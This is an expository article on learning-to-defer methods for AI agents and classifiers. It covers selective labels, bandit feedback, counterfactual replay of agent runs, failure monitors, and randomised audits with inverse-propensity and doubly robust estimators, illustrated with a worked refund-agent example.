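# Selective labels and counterfactual outcomes in learning when agents should defer

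## What stays unseen when an agent acts or defers

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about automated systems that can either decide a case themselves or hand it to a reviewer. The reviewer is normally a human, though some experiments use a stronger AI model. The system may be a classifier that reads X-rays or, more recently, an AI agent that issues refunds, edits records and sends messages. It needs a deferral rule, a function π that takes what the system can observe about a case, x, and returns *act* or *defer*. The system carries out its own choice if the rule returns *act* and lets the reviewer decide if it returns *defer*.

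A good rule defers the cases where the reviewer does enough better than the agent to justify the reviewer's time. An operator mostly can't identify those cases directly from past records, because each record contains only half of the comparison. If the agent acted, nobody knows what a reviewer would have decided, and if a reviewer decided, the agent's choice never took effect and had no consequences to record. Which half is recorded depends on the old deferral rule, which the operator is trying to improve.

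### Two outcomes per case

Statisticians handle this situation with potential outcomes. Each case has two: Y(act), the result if the agent acts, and Y(defer), the result if the reviewer decides. Both are net of costs, so the reviewer's time is subtracted from Y(defer). The log holds only the outcome of the option taken. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) explicitly applies this framework to deferral. Deferral corresponds to the treatment in a medical trial, and the two potential outcomes are whether the model gets the case right and whether the human does.

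The value of a rule is the average result it would produce over the cases that arrive:

V(π) = E[Y(π(x))]

The deferral advantage is the average gain from deferring among cases that look alike to the system:

τ(x) = E[Y(defer) − Y(act) | x]

A positive τ(x) means that deferring is better for cases of that description. Nobody can observe the difference for a single case, but an average over many similar cases is a more modest target, and it is all a rule needs. To see why, split the value into two parts:

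V(π) = E[Y(act)] + E[τ(x) · 1{π(x) = defer}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is what the agent would achieve with no reviewer, and it is the same for every rule. So the best rule defers when τ(x) is above zero and acts when it is below. A rule that makes the wrong choice on a case loses |τ(x)| on average. The rule's regret is the sum of these losses divided by the total number of cases.

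Many systems defer based on a simpler quantity, the agent's own uncertainty, which does not measure whether deferring would improve the outcome. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor who receives the deferred cases does even worse on that kind, the model should not defer, even when its uncertainty is high. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make the same point for agents built on large language models. Two half-finished tasks can carry the same risk of failure, but if a handoff would rescue only one of them, it is worthwhile only for that one. Even a perfectly accurate failure score would not distinguish the two tasks, because it describes Y(act) and leaves out Y(defer).

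### A refund agent and its misleading log

In an invented example, a company's refund agent receives 1,000 cases, of which 800 are simple and 200 are odd. A case counts as a success if the company settles it correctly, and each review deducts 0.05 of a success.

| | Simple cases | Odd cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 |
| Success rate if the agent acts | 95% | 60% |
| Success rate if a reviewer decides | 97% | 90% |
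| Average Y(defer), after the review cost | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Deferral advantage τ | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| Cases the current rule executes | 760 | 20 |
| Cases the current rule defers | 40 | 180 |

The current rule executes 95% of simple cases and 10% of odd ones. In the resulting log, the agent succeeded on 722 simple and 12 odd cases, which is 734 of 780, or 94.1%. The reviewer succeeded on an expected 38.8 simple and 162 odd cases, which is 200.8 of 220, or 91.3%. The agent looks better overall and costs nothing extra, even though the reviewer is better on both simple and odd cases.

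The reversal occurs because nearly all of the agent's cases were simple and most of the reviewer's were odd. If the company had split the cases at random, the agent would have scored 88% and the reviewer 95.6%. The reviewer looks bad because the current rule is fairly good at spotting hard cases, and a rule that spots them more reliably gives the reviewer a harder set of cases.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) illustrates it with insulin. In pooled data, larger doses go together with higher blood sugar. Concluding from the refund log that the reviewer is a waste of money would be the same mistake as concluding from those data that insulin raises blood sugar.

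A manager who did draw that conclusion would switch the reviews off, expect 94.1% and get 88%. The company's value per case, net of review costs, would fall from 0.924 under the current rule to 0.880. Sending everything to review would also be worse than the current rule, at 0.906, even though the reviewer is better on both kinds of case. On simple cases, the two extra points of accuracy are worth less than the review costs. The best rule acts on simple cases and defers odd ones, for a value of 0.930, so the current rule's regret is about 0.006 per case. Of the 6.2 successes the current rule forgoes, 5 come from the 20 cases of the odd kind that the agent handled.

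### Three literatures and their records

The refund log contains only the result of the path each case took. Other records are missing different information, and three lines of research developed around different gaps.

The term selective labels comes from work on bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, asked how to tell whether a predictive model would do better than judges at deciding whom to release before trial. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant. Judges don't release people at random, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a fair sample, and a judge may have reacted to something that never reached the file. (Their proposed remedy, contraction, makes use of differences between decision-makers.)

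D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the same gap while consulting for a microlending company as a student. When the software was stricter than the loan officers, he could check it against repayment data. When it would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check. Sometimes whether an outcome is observed depends on two decisions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a bank can observe whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the application and the applicant then accepts the terms.

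De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) observe in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such data learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of an outcome among cases that the human decision-maker let through (D = 1). The user wanted P(Y | X), the chance among all cases. The same problem arises for an agent when executed actions have visible results but deferred cases tend to end in a refusal, which leaves no result to observe.

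Bandit feedback comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem about a gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine just played. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to Robbins in 1952 and uses web advertising to describe its modern form, in which a site learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed but learns nothing about the ones it didn't display. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) identifies two separate faults in such logs. They contain too many of the options the old system favoured and no feedback on the options it passed over. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues extended this setting to teams of humans and algorithms in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021). They used logs of purely human decisions to train a router that divides future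 cases between human and algorithm, with a cost for each human decision.

The founding work on learning to defer assumed a much fuller record. Earlier systems that could decline to predict incurred a fixed penalty each time they did. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the human's loss on the case, which requires a true label and a human prediction for every training example. They found real decision data so hard to obtain that they tested the method on partly synthetic data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) likewise trains on triples of case, true label and expert prediction. If the true probabilities were known, its best rule would be to defer when the expert's chance of being right on cases like x is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. This rule again follows the sign of τ(x), with a correct answer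 worth 1 and no penalty for review.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain why a working business rarely has such triples. In their running example, online fraud detection, analysts might see only the 5% of purchases that were hardest for the model. When a purchase is declined, the business never learns whether it was fraudulent. Once a deferral system is running, its records contain human predictions only for the cases it deferred, so the operator can't retrain it the way it was first trained.

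In another pattern, the missing outcomes are on the opposite side from those in bail. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. If the model's answer is accepted, no one learns whether it was right. Experts return the correct answers to deferred questions after a wait in the queue, and those answers also show whether the model had been right.

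| Kind of record | What it reveals when the agent acts | What it reveals when the agent defers | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and human prediction for every case | Both outcomes | Both outcomes | Madras and colleagues; Mozannar and Sontag |
| Outcomes only for executed cases (selective labels) | The result of the action | No result | Bail, in Lakkaraju and colleagues; loans, in D'Amour |
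| Labels only for deferred cases | Nothing | The correct answer, hence whether the agent was right | Saketos and colleagues |
| Payoff of the path taken (bandit feedback) | Y(act) | Y(defer) | Dudík and colleagues; the refund log |
| True labels throughout, with the model's answer kept on deferred cases | Whether the model was right | Whether the model was right and whether the human was | One of two settings in Palomba and colleagues |

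Which mistakes stay hidden depends on which cases have recorded outcomes. If outcomes appear only for executed cases, the data contain no evidence of the successes lost by deferring too much. If labels appear only for deferred cases, the errors the agent makes when it is allowed to act too often go unrecorded.

### Proposal, decision, consequence

"The missing outcome" covers three different things that an operator may or may not have: what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided, and what happened afterward. Some are harder to recover than others.

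The agent's proposal is the easiest missing piece to recover. D'Amour notes that an operator can run an AI system retrospectively on cases that humans have already decided, and usually knows exactly what inputs the system had. But Palomba and colleagues list situations in which calling the model is costly, has side effects or discloses sensitive data, and a system's owner may not want to show an outside auditor the withheld predictions. A company that saves the agent's proposal before each deferral avoids most of these problems.

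It is harder to find out what a reviewer would have decided on a case the agent executed. A loan officer who decided an application with the help of software can't also decide it without that help. A company can pay reviewers to judge a sample of executed cases afterwards, but this takes up the time the deferral rule was meant to save, and people may judge differently when their answer has no consequences.

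No amount of spending can reveal the real outcome of a choice that nobody carried out. Suppose the agent proposed to pay a refund and the reviewer refused it. Even if a log contains both decisions, it can show only what happened after the refusal. The customer may have been dishonest, but the payment that might have exposed the fraud never went out. This problem doesn't arise in classification tasks, because a true label can be used to score any answer, including one that nobody gave, while a payoff is observed only for the choice that was carried out.

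When the agent and the reviewer reach the same decision, though, the outcome observed for one can also show what would have happened with the other. This inference assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or what happened to other cases. D'Amour finds this assumption built into the notation of a recent framework for evaluating AI-assisted decisions. The part about other cases is doubtful when reviewers are overworked. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, every deferred question lengthens the queue for those that follow, so the loss from deferring one case depends on how many others the rule has deferred.

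### Overlap and no hidden confounding

The refund log gives a misleading estimate only when someone pools its cases. Suppose it also records whether each case was simple or odd, and the agent succeeds on 95% of the simple cases and 60% of the odd ones. An operator can weight these rates by each kind's share of all cases: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. This is the correct success rate for a rule that executes everything, and the company can calculate it without running that rule. Estimating how a new rule would perform from data gathered under another is called off-policy evaluation. Most of its methods, including those that reweight the log instead of averaging within groups, rely on two conditions.

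The first is overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of being acted on and some chance of being deferred. The logging probability, or propensity, is the probability that the old rule would choose the option recorded in the log. For odd cases in the example, it is 0.10 for acting and 0.90 for deferring, so overlap holds. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) states the condition formally as 0 < c₁ ≤ e(x) ≤ c₂ < 1, where e(x) would here be the probability of deferral and the two constants keep it away from 0 and 1. Dudík and colleagues require only that the old rule had some chance of choosing whatever the new rule would choose, so a rule that defers every odd case can be evaluated without any odd cases that the agent handled.

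Even when overlap holds, there can be too few cases for a precise estimate. The 60% estimate for odd cases comes from only 20 cases and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The reviewer's 97% on simple cases comes from 40 and has a standard error of nearly 3 points, as large as the deferral advantage that the estimate should help measure. In many institutions, overlap fails entirely. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where some charges can make a defendant ineligible for pre-trial release, so no outcomes exist for such people.

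The other condition is the absence of hidden confounding. Among cases that look the same in the record, the path taken must be unrelated to how the case would have turned out. In the example, this condition would fail if staff let the agent handle those 20 odd cases because the customer had attached a receipt, the log didn't record receipts, and the agent would succeed on only 40% of the other 180. The agent's logged success rate on odd cases would still be 60%, so the operator would still compute 88% for executing everything, but the true figure would be 84.4%. A log ten times as long would only make the operator more confident in the same wrong answer.

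Nothing in the log reveals such an error. Gao and colleagues assume the condition for their own method, but they say that data alone generally can't establish it and that doing so requires domain knowledge. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers when a judge may have seen more than the record contains. It obtains single figures by assuming both that the record accounts for the selection and that overlap is strict.

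For AI agents, overlap and the absence of hidden confounding are hard to achieve together. When people decide which cases to hand over, similar cases often go different ways, which helps overlap, but people also act on information they don't record, which can cause hidden confounding. When software decides, an operator can log every input it used, which largely removes hidden confounding. But software with a fixed threshold treats identical cases identically, which removes overlap. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that with a deterministic logging rule, it is easy to construct problems in which learning stays suboptimal no matter how much data arrives. If the refund rule had deferred every odd case, its log would be the same whether the agent could handle 60% of them or all of them.

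## Running the same case both ways

When an agent works inside a simulator, a researcher can observe both outcomes of a case by returning the whole environment to an earlier state. The researcher lets the agent carry on from that state, records the result, then restores the state and hands the same case to a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues call this prefix branching, where the prefix is the part of a run before the decision. Because the researcher runs every option on every selected case, the comparison does not require overlap in an old log or the absence of hidden confounding.

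### From a replayed run to a deferral rule

The method starts with ordinary runs in which the agent works alone and a program records each action and each response. The researcher picks points in these runs where a handoff might have made sense. For each point, the program restarts the environment and repeats the recorded actions up to that point. Zhang and colleagues keep a replay only if it matches the original run at every step. From the end of each replay they keep, they try three options in turn: letting the agent continue to the end, handing over to the reviewer, and stopping the run.

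Each branch then gets a score. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, success adds 1, failure subtracts 1, a handoff subtracts 0.05, and each step subtracts 0.01. Stopping scores 0. Suppose at some prefix the agent would fail after ten more steps, while the reviewer would finish the task in eight. Continuing scores −1 − 0.10 = −1.10, and handing off scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.87. A rule that hands off has no regret on this case, one that stops has a regret of 0.87, and one that lets the agent continue has a regret of 1.97.

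These scores become the training labels. The model trained on them receives only what was available at the prefix. On ALFWorld, that is 26 numbers, including the step count, the action type, the task type and the agent's stated confidence. Once deployed, the rule computes the same numbers and chooses an option without running any trial branches.

Hindsight could make the problem easier. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked AI models to repair failing runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model could replace one action, after which the original agent continued alone. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole failed run, it raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 percentage points. When it followed the same 62 runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, it raised the rate by 30.6 points. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two settings.

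The replay check is harder to pass when a run includes replies from language models and outside services. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) record every such reply, feed it back during the replay, and abort if the agent's request doesn't match the record. This reproduces the earlier steps faithfully only if the rest of the program is deterministic and the researcher has reset, isolated or restored any outside state that matters. Even then, the steps after the replayed prefix can still vary. With the models' sampling temperature set to zero, replays reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns.

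A replay can also contain a mistake even when its state matches the recording. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied branching to simulated robot arms. In all 3,000 replays, the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly. A stricter test, with random disturbances switched off, still showed that some restored robots received mismatched observations, and the researchers had to rerun the affected branches.

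### Why failure risk is the wrong target

Many monitoring systems learn to predict whether an agent will fail and intervene when the predicted risk crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues built such a system on ALFWorld for two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the simulator's own planning program as the reviewer. The failure score predicted failures moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.74. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But deciding when to intervene based on this score led to an average regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a rule trained on the branch results.

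Those two rules differed in several ways, so the researchers ran a tighter comparison. They kept the 26 inputs, the learning algorithm and the method of choosing thresholds, and changed only the label the model learned to predict. They repeated the comparison on a second set of prefixes, spread evenly over each run. The method in the last row of the table compares two predictions, so it needed a slightly different decision step.

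| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, prefixes spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the reviewer would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Deferral advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of handing off | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Value of continuing and value of handing off, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

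Switching the label from failure to the value of handing off cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. A more detailed label for what happens if the agent continues barely reduced regret, and the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero. So the failure label performs poorly mainly because it omits Y(defer), the outcome if the agent defers, and much less because it is binary.

The deferral advantage did worse than the value of handing off alone because the agent can also stop. If continuing is worth −1.1 and handing off is worth −0.3, the deferral advantage is large and positive, but stopping is the best choice. The planner's chance of success also indicates whether anyone can still complete the task, so a low chance suggests that the agent would fail too.

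This shortcut works only when the reviewer is strong. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the planner after two steps, regret was 0.316 for the model that predicted only the value of handing off, 0.232 for the failure label, and 0.106 for the model that predicted both values. These figures come from six runs, but the order was the same when the planner stopped after three steps. When the reviewer's quality is unknown, it is safer to estimate both outcomes and compare them.

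### What recalibration can't repair

A common response to a poor risk score is to calibrate it, so that of the cases with a score of 0.7, about 70% really fail. Standard methods pass the score s through an increasing function T. But for any strictly increasing T,

T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t.

Calibration changes the scores but not the order of the cases, so some threshold on the old score selects the same group of cases as any given threshold on the new score.

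On ALFWorld, the problem was how the scores ordered the cases. Among prefixes with a failure score above 0.7, the best action was to intervene on 46% and to quit on 48%, with the two mixed together across the whole range. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the resulting rule's regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function and so gives some cases with different scores the same score, raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

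The unavoidable loss has a simple formula. Let Q_a(h) be the expected value of option a at prefix h, and let s be the score that the rule uses. Then

loss = E[max_a Q_a(h)] − E[max_a E(Q_a(h) | s)].

The first term is the value of choosing with full knowledge of the prefix, and the second is the highest value any rule based on s can achieve. Suppose two equally common situations have the same score. A handoff is worth 0.8 in one and −1.1 in the other, and continuing is worth −1.1 in both. Someone who could tell them apart would hand off the first and stop the second, for an average of 0.4. A rule based only on the score can do no better than stop both, for an average of 0, and more data would not close that gap.

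Failure risk is enough to decide when to defer in one situation, when an intervention always succeeds at the same cost. Y(defer) is then the same for every case, so the deferral advantage depends only on how likely the agent is to fail. Zhang and colleagues created this situation on two sets of questions by replacing the intervention with the known correct answer, which was worth 0.9 after costs. If the agent continued, a correct answer was worth 1 and a wrong answer lost 0.5, so continuing with failure probability p was worth 1 − 1.5p on average. The best rule was to intervene whenever p exceeded 1/15.

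They ran that test because the gains on these questions had been small. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts. The original intervention only asked the same model to answer again with a tool. Training on branch results lowered regret by 0.029 on GSM8K and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the interval includes zero. With correct answers supplied, the gain under a fixed type of rule rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The researchers take this as a sign that a weak intervention had limited the gain on GSM8K, and that the failure score already provided more of the information needed for the decision on HotpotQA. But since failure risk is sufficient for the decision in the altered test, the remaining gain in that test must come from estimating the risk better.

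### A live test with a stronger model

In the offline branch data, an agent that continues runs to the end, but a deployed rule gets another chance to hand off after every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze their rules and ran them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer.

| Rule | Episodes handed off | Episodes that succeeded | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
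| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand off when failure risk is high | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Choose by predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |

The rule trained on branch results handed off less often than the failure-based rule and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than handing off every episode, which is possible because GPT-5.4 failed on 60% of episodes when it took them all. The comparison supports the change of training target, but it doesn't show that the resulting system is worth running. The scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success, so a rule that quits at the first decision has an average value of −0.010. The best rule beat it by 0.030, and the researchers report no confidence interval for that difference. They also can't say how much of the improvement over the failure-based rule came from choosing better handoffs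 and how much came from giving up at better moments.

### The break-even failure rate

Prefix branching helps choose which cases to hand over, but an operator may first want to know whether an intervention helps on average. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple condition for this by running the same tasks with and without the intervention. The intervention was a critic, a small model that predicted failure and then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

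Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help. Of those failures, the intervention turns a share r into successes, the recovery rate. Of the tasks the agent would have completed, it turns a share d into failures, the disruption rate. The gain is pr and the loss is (1 − p)d, so

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when p(r + d) > d, that is, when

p > d / (r + d).

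If the intervention also reduces the average number of successes per task by c, the numerator becomes d + c. The same calculation applies to a handoff, where r is the reviewer's success rate on tasks the agent would fail and d is the reviewer's failure rate on tasks the agent would complete.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the agent failed about 89% of the time. The critic's interventions had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed more often than that, and the predicted benefit was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

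That agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because within one pilot, comparing p with d/(r + d) is algebraically the same as checking which version succeeded more often. The threshold adds information only if r and d stay the same when the tasks get easier or harder, and Vasudev and colleagues have not tested whether they hold for other kinds of task. The estimate of d is also based on very few cases, since an agent with a 10.7% success rate completes only about five tasks out of 50. If the true recovery rate were 9% and the true disruption rate 70%, the threshold would be 89%, and the predicted benefit would vanish.

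The evidence of harm is much stronger. On HotpotQA, the critic reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, even though the critic had an AUROC of 0.94 over all the agents tested and 0.90 on MiniMax-M2.1 alone. The share of questions this agent left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated interruptions used up its allowance of steps. In all the disrupted runs the researchers analysed, across agents, the agent would have been right within its first two steps. In one example, an agent based on a different model immediately had the right answer to a question about a film's cast, but after three interventions it ran out of steps and gave no answer.

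Better timing would not have fixed this intervention. An agent based on Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly without help, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Knowing in advance which runs would fail would have added only 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Calibration changed how often the critic intervened, because the researchers kept its trigger fixed at 0.6. For the agent based on GLM-4.7, interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task, but raising the trigger on the uncalibrated score could have had the same effect.

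A high AUROC can also mislead when researchers pool runs from many tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can then score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it cannot tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

Recovery and disruption depend on both the agent and the intervention, so changing either can change whether intervening helps or harms. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped a 27-billion-parameter coding agent whenever a monitor predicted failure. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved problems from 66.6% to 66.8%. With the same alarms, giving the new attempt access to the interrupted code edits raised it to 71.8%. Of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed after restarting from scratch and 8.8% failed after restarting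 with the edits. Advice from a stronger model raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's score by 4.2 points but lowered the 27-billion-parameter agent's by 3.2.

A monitor may be worth using only if its false alarms are very rare. In the robot experiments of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, an alarm stopped the attempt and reset the robot. On one set of tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, and a simple monitor caught 88% of those failures. Each catch saved time equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset, whereas each false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets because it threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitor would break even if it raised false alarms on 1.01% of otherwise successful attempts, but its actual rate was 7.25%. The monitors tested passed on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. They passed in none of 15 when the researchers compared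 their losses with those of never intervening. Every failure in this experiment was a timeout, and stopping early would save far more if a failure could break the robot or its surroundings.

### Human reviewers, stronger agents and irreversible actions

In place of human reviewers, Zhang and colleagues used a planner, steps from a known solution, a second attempt by the same model and GPT-5.4 in these experiments. A program can take over a restored case hundreds of times, but a person would tire and remember earlier attempts. A company using human reviewers would therefore have to keep the number of branches small.

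Running only some of the branches may be enough. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with four options, Zhang and colleagues started with records of what happened when the agent continued, then chose which of 480 additional branches to run. Running the 120 that the model was least certain about kept 92% of the gain from running all 480, compared with 79% for 120 chosen at random. The gain was measured against a failure-based rule that could use only three of the four options, so some of it may come from having the fourth. A company could manage 120 human reviews, but nobody has shown that this selection method works as well when reviewers disagree with one another or change their minds.

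The agents in the main branching study were also small by the standards of late 2026. Stronger agents fail less often, and their failures may be less repeatable. Canale and Soulis had a stronger agent make 210 first attempts at 70 tasks to collect failures. Only three failures recurred when the agent tried the task again. When the researchers replayed those three runs without any correction, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A single failed branch from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of what would usually happen.

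Zhang and colleagues ran each branch once in their main experiments. To see how much this mattered, they repeated continuing and handing off five times at 72 prefixes in each of two simulators, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The best option changed at three prefixes in ALFWorld and six in ScienceWorld, mostly where the options were nearly equal. The measured advantage of their rule stayed almost the same. Picking the better of two noisy single-run results after the fact also overstates what any rule could have achieved. This inflates every rule's regret by the same amount on the same branches, so the differences between rules are more trustworthy than the regrets themselves.

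Crediting an intervention with every success that follows it overstates its effect, because some of those runs would have succeeded anyway. To account for this, Canale and Soulis run five continuations with the correction and five with a placebo, in which they restore the run and replay the agent's original action. When they replayed the original action at a random step in runs that had failed, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. *Sentry* (2026) reports a similar control for an automatic repair system. From 200 restored states, 60.5% of the branches with help overcame their immediate difficulty, compared with 33.5% of the branches without it. The help therefore added 27 percentage points, less than half of the 60.5% it would have been credited with if there had been no control.

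The most restrictive requirement is being able to restore the world to its state before the decision. A test program can restore files, databases and a simulated robot, but it can't make a customer forget an email or reverse a payment as if it had never been sent. A company can copy its records into a simulated office and try both options there, but the simulator will then generate the customers' responses. For actions that reach real people, the company has to estimate the deferral advantage by comparing different cases.

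## Random exceptions to the rule and the estimates they allow

Cases the agent handled can be safely compared with cases it deferred if chance alone decided which ones it handled. An operator can arrange this by adding occasional random exceptions to the deferral rule. In a random release, the system lets the agent handle a case that the rule would defer. In a random audit, the system sends a reviewer a case that the rule would let the agent handle.

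The refund log could have come from such a scheme. Suppose the company's rule is to act on simple cases and defer odd ones, and a random draw reverses the decision for 5% of simple cases and 10% of odd ones. The expected log is the same as before, with 40 simple cases going to review and the agent handling 20 odd ones. But a receipt that the log doesn't mention can no longer influence which odd cases the agent handles, so those 20 differ from the other 180 only by chance. The draw therefore ensures both overlap and no hidden confounding, but it leads to 6.2 fewer successes per 1,000 cases than the best rule.

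### What each exception reveals

A release reveals Y(act) for cases that the rule normally keeps from the agent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why the payments company Stripe needed releases. When Stripe's fraud model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. A model trained a year later with the same features and algorithm did much worse in testing, which Manapat attributes to the first model's blocking having changed the data. To fix this, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

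Lenders also cannot see whether the applicants they reject would have repaid, but they rarely approve loans at random to find out. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, and they knew of only one earlier group of studies with similar data. Most researchers test their methods on applicants whom a lender accepted, which Kozodoi and colleagues found misleading.

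An audit reveals Y(defer) for cases the agent normally handles only if the reviewer decides before any action is taken. If the agent pays a refund and a reviewer checks the case the next day, the recorded outcome is still Y(act). The check may show that the agent made a mistake, but not what would have happened if the reviewer had handled the case. A reviewer deciding beforehand might have asked the customer for a photograph of the damaged goods, and the later reviewer already knows what the agent did. Audited cases should also arrive unmarked through the ordinary queue, or reviewers may give them unusual care.

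For both kinds of exception, the system must record the probability at the time of the draw. Stripe logged each payment's score, its probability of getting through, the decision the model alone would have made, and the decision after the draw. Manapat also advises making one draw for a whole payment session, because ten attempts with the same stolen card are not independent. One draw per claim also makes sense for refunds, because a customer who submitted an odd claim ten times and got a fresh 10% draw each time would have a 65% chance of at least one release.

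### Inverse propensity weighting

Each odd case that the agent handled had a 10% chance of reaching it, so it stands in for ten odd cases. Inverse propensity weighting applies this idea to the whole log. To evaluate a new rule π, keep the cases in which the logged option aᵢ matches the one π would choose, and divide each outcome yᵢ by the logging probability pᵢ:

wᵢ = 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} / pᵢ

V̂_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ

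To see why this works, take cases of description x that the new rule would execute, and let p(x) be the probability that the old system executed them. Then

E[1{A = act} · Y / p(x) | x] = p(x) · E[Y(act) | x, A = act] / p(x) = E[Y(act) | x].

The probability cancels as long as it is above zero, which is the overlap condition. The last step requires that there be no hidden confounding, and a random draw guarantees this.

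For a rule that executes everything, the refund log gives

722/0.95 + 12/0.10 = 760 + 120 = 880

successes per 1,000 cases. That is the true 88%, whereas the agent's raw success rate in the log was 94.1%. The same log can score other rules. For the rule that acts on simple cases and defers odd ones, the 180 odd cases under review brought 162 successes, or 153 after review costs. The estimate is (722/0.95 + 153/0.90)/1,000 = 0.930, which is again correct. Manapat points out that an ordinary A/B test compares two models, while a log with known probabilities can test any number of them afterwards.

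He uses invented figures to illustrate how to estimate the share of fraud a model catches. Of a million payments, the model would block 100,000, and Stripe releases 5% of those at random. If 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments are fraudulent, each counts 20 times because Stripe released one in 20, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among the payments the model would block. Another 10,000 frauds are among the payments it allows. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

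### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Inverse propensity weighting is correct on average, but large weights make any single estimate noisy. Suppose the draw releases 25 odd cases instead of 20, and 15 of them succeed. The agent's success rate on the released odd cases is still 60%, but the estimate rises to (760 + 150)/1,000 = 91%. With the same draw, the estimate for an agent that never failed would be 105%.

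The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average, so it always falls within the range of the observed outcomes. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. With 25 released cases, the weights add up to 1,050, and the estimate is 910/1,050, or 86.7%.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model μ̂(x) that predicts the outcome of whatever option the new rule would choose. It starts from the predictions and uses the weighted cases only to correct them:

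V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ [μ̂(xᵢ) + wᵢ (yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ))]

Suppose the model overestimates the agent's success rate on odd cases, predicting 90%. The predictions alone would give an estimated success rate of 94% for the rule that executes everything. But the model predicted 18 successes among the 20 released cases, and only 12 occurred. Dividing the shortfall of 6 by the release probability of 0.10 gives a correction of 60 successes per 1,000 cases, which brings the estimate back down to 88%.

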